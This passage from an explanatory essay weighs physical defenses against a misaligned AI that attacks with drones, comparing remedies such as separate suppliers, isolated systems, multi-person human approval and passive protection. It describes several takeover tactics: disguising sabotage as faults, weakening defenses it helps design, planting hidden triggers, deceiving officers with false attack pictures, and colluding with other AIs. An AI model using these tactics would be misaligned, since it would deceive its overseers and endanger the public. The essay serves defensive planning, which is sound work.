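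### Does the law hold defenders back?

Another argument is that defenders must obey the law, while an AI attacker can ignore it. An attacker can copy itself onto stolen servers or pay helpers with stolen money. A defensive AI that broke into a private data center to stop the attacker might be committing a crime, and its owners would be liable.

Legal limits put defenders at a disadvantage, but not in every respect. Peacetime drone laws left many sites unable to respond to drones, though legislatures have since loosened some of those laws. The law also helps defenders a great deal by giving them budgets, search warrants, cooperation from companies and the right to build in the open. Still, even simple protection can run into legal trouble, as Ukraine's regional power companies found with concrete shelters.

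An AI that stays within the law is harder to stop, because it could buy land, rent servers and order robots through human partners without giving the police a reason to act. The AI in *AI 2027* mostly follows the rules until it is strong enough to ignore them. Exempting defensive AIs from the law would let them act sooner against a suspect, but then the courts couldn't restrain these powerful AIs if they turned out to be misaligned themselves.

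### When the defense becomes the weapon

The defenses that work best against fast drones are also the ones a misaligned AI could most easily use. A crew may have only seconds to act against a jet-powered drone, so the obvious solution is software that combines data from every sensor in the region, identifies the drone and launches an interceptor. A country that buys enough of this equipment will have thousands of armed machines under networked AI control. Because these machines are already inside the area they protect, an attacker who took them over wouldn't have to get past any defenses.

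Governments are under pressure to build such systems anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that military systems already make targeting decisions faster than people can verify them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects armies to integrate advanced AI within a few years because those that don't would lose. He compares promises to keep a human in the loop to earlier promises not to connect AI to the internet.

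*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that small wars make armies more likely to deploy misaligned AI systems and to give those systems dangerous powers, in conditions where people struggle to notice a problem. The paper presents these as hypotheses, with less evidence behind them than its claims about escalation and terrorism. Ukraine's shortage of interceptor pilots creates pressure to automate, but it doesn't show that any of the software there is misaligned.

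Ordinary security measures might detect a misaligned AI that hacked into the defense from outside. But if the armed forces had installed the AI themselves, there would be no break-in to detect, because it would already have valid passwords and a legitimate reason to give orders. *AI 2027* describes an especially difficult case, in which the misaligned AI also runs its company's cybersecurity.

The AI might let an attack through rather than fire on anyone itself. Suppose a city stops 90 of 100 drones, and interceptors account for 63 of them. If the interceptors stay on the ground and the other weapons still stop only 27, 73 drones get through instead of 10. Failing to launch could also look like an ordinary fault, whereas attacking a government building would reveal the problem at once.

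An AI could weaken a defense while helping to design it. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, points out in the LessWrong discussion that defensive technology in such a scenario would come from the same AIs that people need protection from. Those AIs could leave out the crucial defenses or build poor versions. Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising projects and treating any good idea the AI missed as a warning sign. Kokotajlo doubts people would ever agree on what an omission proved.

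Drone defense is easier to check than most technology, because a buyer can fly real drones at an interceptor and count the hits. Such a test would expose a poor design, but not an interceptor that worked perfectly until it received a secret signal.

### Comparing the remedies

The four main remedies protect against different failures.

| Remedy | If the AI hacks in | If the AI already runs the defense | Main cost |
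|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suppliers | Limits how much it can take | Helps unless the AIs collude | More training and spare parts |
| Isolated systems | Makes entry much harder | Limits its reach | Less warning, slower updates |
| Human approval | Helps if the controls are separate | Helps if people have independent information | Slower response |
| Protection without weapons | Leaves nothing to turn on people | Leaves nothing to turn on people | Protects fewer things |

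Buying from separate suppliers prevents one flaw from disabling every system. If a country buys from three companies and each system has a 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 percent. The chance that at least one is compromised is 27 percent, so the country accepts a higher risk of partial failure in return for a lower risk of total failure. These figures assume that the systems are independent, but most Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components, so different brands may share the same weak part.

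The systems are even less likely to be independent if they use advanced AI. Demski expects even hundreds of companies to train similar AIs, because they would use similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the discussion, thinks an army might well buy AIs from several companies but fears that the AIs could all be misaligned and collude. Karnofsky likewise argues that a balance of power among AIs doesn't help if they cooperate against people.

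Davidson questions whether an AI would choose other AIs as partners. An AI that reported the others to humans could be rewarded under laws that people have reason to uphold, while AIs plotting a takeover would have to rely on promises from known liars. A human posing as an AI might also be able to join any channel the AIs used to coordinate. Finnveden supports offering deals but thinks that people probably wouldn't offer enough, and that at some level of AI ability people couldn't tell which side was telling the truth. Using separate suppliers therefore protects well against hacking, but it is uncertain how well it protects against very capable AIs.

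**Isolated systems** have no connection to outside networks. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence must obey physics and mathematics. They imagine an AI trying to intercept a message between two people, who respond by moving their keys offline, shielding their equipment from radio signals and finally using a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. No amount of computing power can break a one-time pad. Vermeer and Heitzenrater want to slow the AI down and make it more likely that someone notices, but they don't expect perfect security.

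An army could similarly protect launch orders with codes that exist only on paper. The AI couldn't calculate a valid code, but it might trick an officer into entering one by showing a false attack on the screen.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people have already defeated several of these safeguards. The Stuxnet computer worm, for example, reached equipment that had no internet connection. The reply also warns that hardening could take years, which would be too long if AI advances quickly. These are good reasons not to rely on isolation alone, although a safeguard that failed against one attack can still stop or delay others.

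Isolation also weakens drone defense, because a crew cut off from the national network might get about a minute's warning of a Geran-4 instead of more than half an hour. A link that physically carries data in only one direction would be a reasonable compromise. The crew would receive tracks from the network, but nobody could use the link to take data out or control the system interactively. False tracks could still deceive the crew, and someone would have to deliver software updates by hand, which is a serious drawback when the enemy changes its drones every few weeks.

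**Human approval** is stronger when several people must agree. If an AI has a 20 percent chance of deceiving any one officer, it has a 0.8 percent chance of deceiving all three, provided the chances are independent. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* considers this the more convincing part of RAND's proposal. The calculation fails if all three officers look at the same AI-generated picture, because one false picture could deceive them all. At least one officer needs a separate source, such as a lookout or an old radar.

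Three people can't approve every shot at a fast drone, but they could unlock the weapons with a physical switch when a raid begins and lock them afterward. If raids lasted an average of two hours a day, the weapons would be unable to fire for the other 22. An AI that could fake a raid might still trick people into unlocking the weapons, but it would risk discovery each time.

Buterin prefers **protection without weapons**. He would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", because a powerful AI could take a centralized system built to find and stop threats and use it for its own purposes, whereas nobody can order a net to attack a crowd.

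Kokotajlo agrees with this as a general preference but notes that it isn't always possible. Societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since they can't keep everyone in body armor. The same limit applies to drones, because a city can't enclose its people the way it can enclose its transformers. Passive protection also doesn't stop an AI that is already inside the control system, which could switch off a transformer even if it were encased in concrete. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, the AI controls water and power systems as well as robots and drones.

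Defenders will probably need all four remedies, but they can reduce the danger by giving software the most freedom over the weapons that would do the least harm if defenders lost control of them. An automatic net launcher would do less harm than an interceptor with an explosive charge, and the interceptor would do less than a Patriot battery that can reach an airliner. This approach is hardest to apply against jet-powered drones, because stopping them takes some of the fastest and most powerful equipment.

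### Where physical defense makes a difference

How much physical defense helps depends on how far the AI is ahead of its rivals, whether it controls factories, and whether it controls military systems.

| Head start | Factories | Military systems | What physical defense can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | None | Stop or limit most attacks |
| Small | Some | None | Hold out while rivals produce countermeasures |
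| Small | None | Some, through hacking | Help where other defenses are separate |
| Large | None | None | Delay the AI or push it toward other methods |
| Large | Many | None | Protect some sites for a time |
| Large | Many | Most | Very little |

An AI with a small head start and no hardware resembles a terrorist group with excellent planners. It has to buy, build or hijack machines, probably with human helpers who might reveal the plan. Interceptors, hardened sites and secure robots make a real difference against such an AI, and also help against human attackers.

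Defense would also do well if the AI had factories but trustworthy rivals were close behind. The contest would look something like the war in Ukraine, with each side countering the other's new weapons. Buterin's argument is most convincing in this case, because the defenders would have similar technology.

If the AI had a large head start but no factories, it could probably find an easier method than attacking defended targets with drones. Good physical defenses might make it spend longer building an industrial base, which would give people more chances to discover it. But discovering it might not be enough to end the threat. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three drastic responses to an AI that has spread worldwide: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AIs to hunt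 it. Vermeer finds that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable. Defenders might therefore be able to stop repeated attacks but not remove the AI behind them.

Once such an AI has many factories, it can build enough drones to overwhelm even a good defense. Suppose one in ten of the million robots built each month in *AI 2027* were an attack drone. If the defense stopped 95 percent of them, which was Ukraine's best rate in 2026, about 5,000 a month would still get through. That is 13 times as many as got through in May 2026 by the same calculation. Hardened sites might survive for a while, but the factories would keep producing more drones.

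If the AI also commands most of the armed forces, it controls the main defense. Other countries' forces and passive protection might still save some people, provided those forces use different systems. Even a small head start could be enough for such an AI, because it would already have weapons.

Defenders might also not know which case they were in. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the "Robot Insurgency" exercise, in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key task was working out who was attacking. Officials who blamed another country might respond by giving their own military AI more freedom, which would help the attacker if that AI were responsible.

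Governments have more influence over the AI's access to weapons than over its head start. A defense ministry can't control how quickly a foreign company improves its models, but it can decide which software may fire its interceptors and who can cut their power. It can also require each new system to pass a test in which the AI running the system tries to misuse it.
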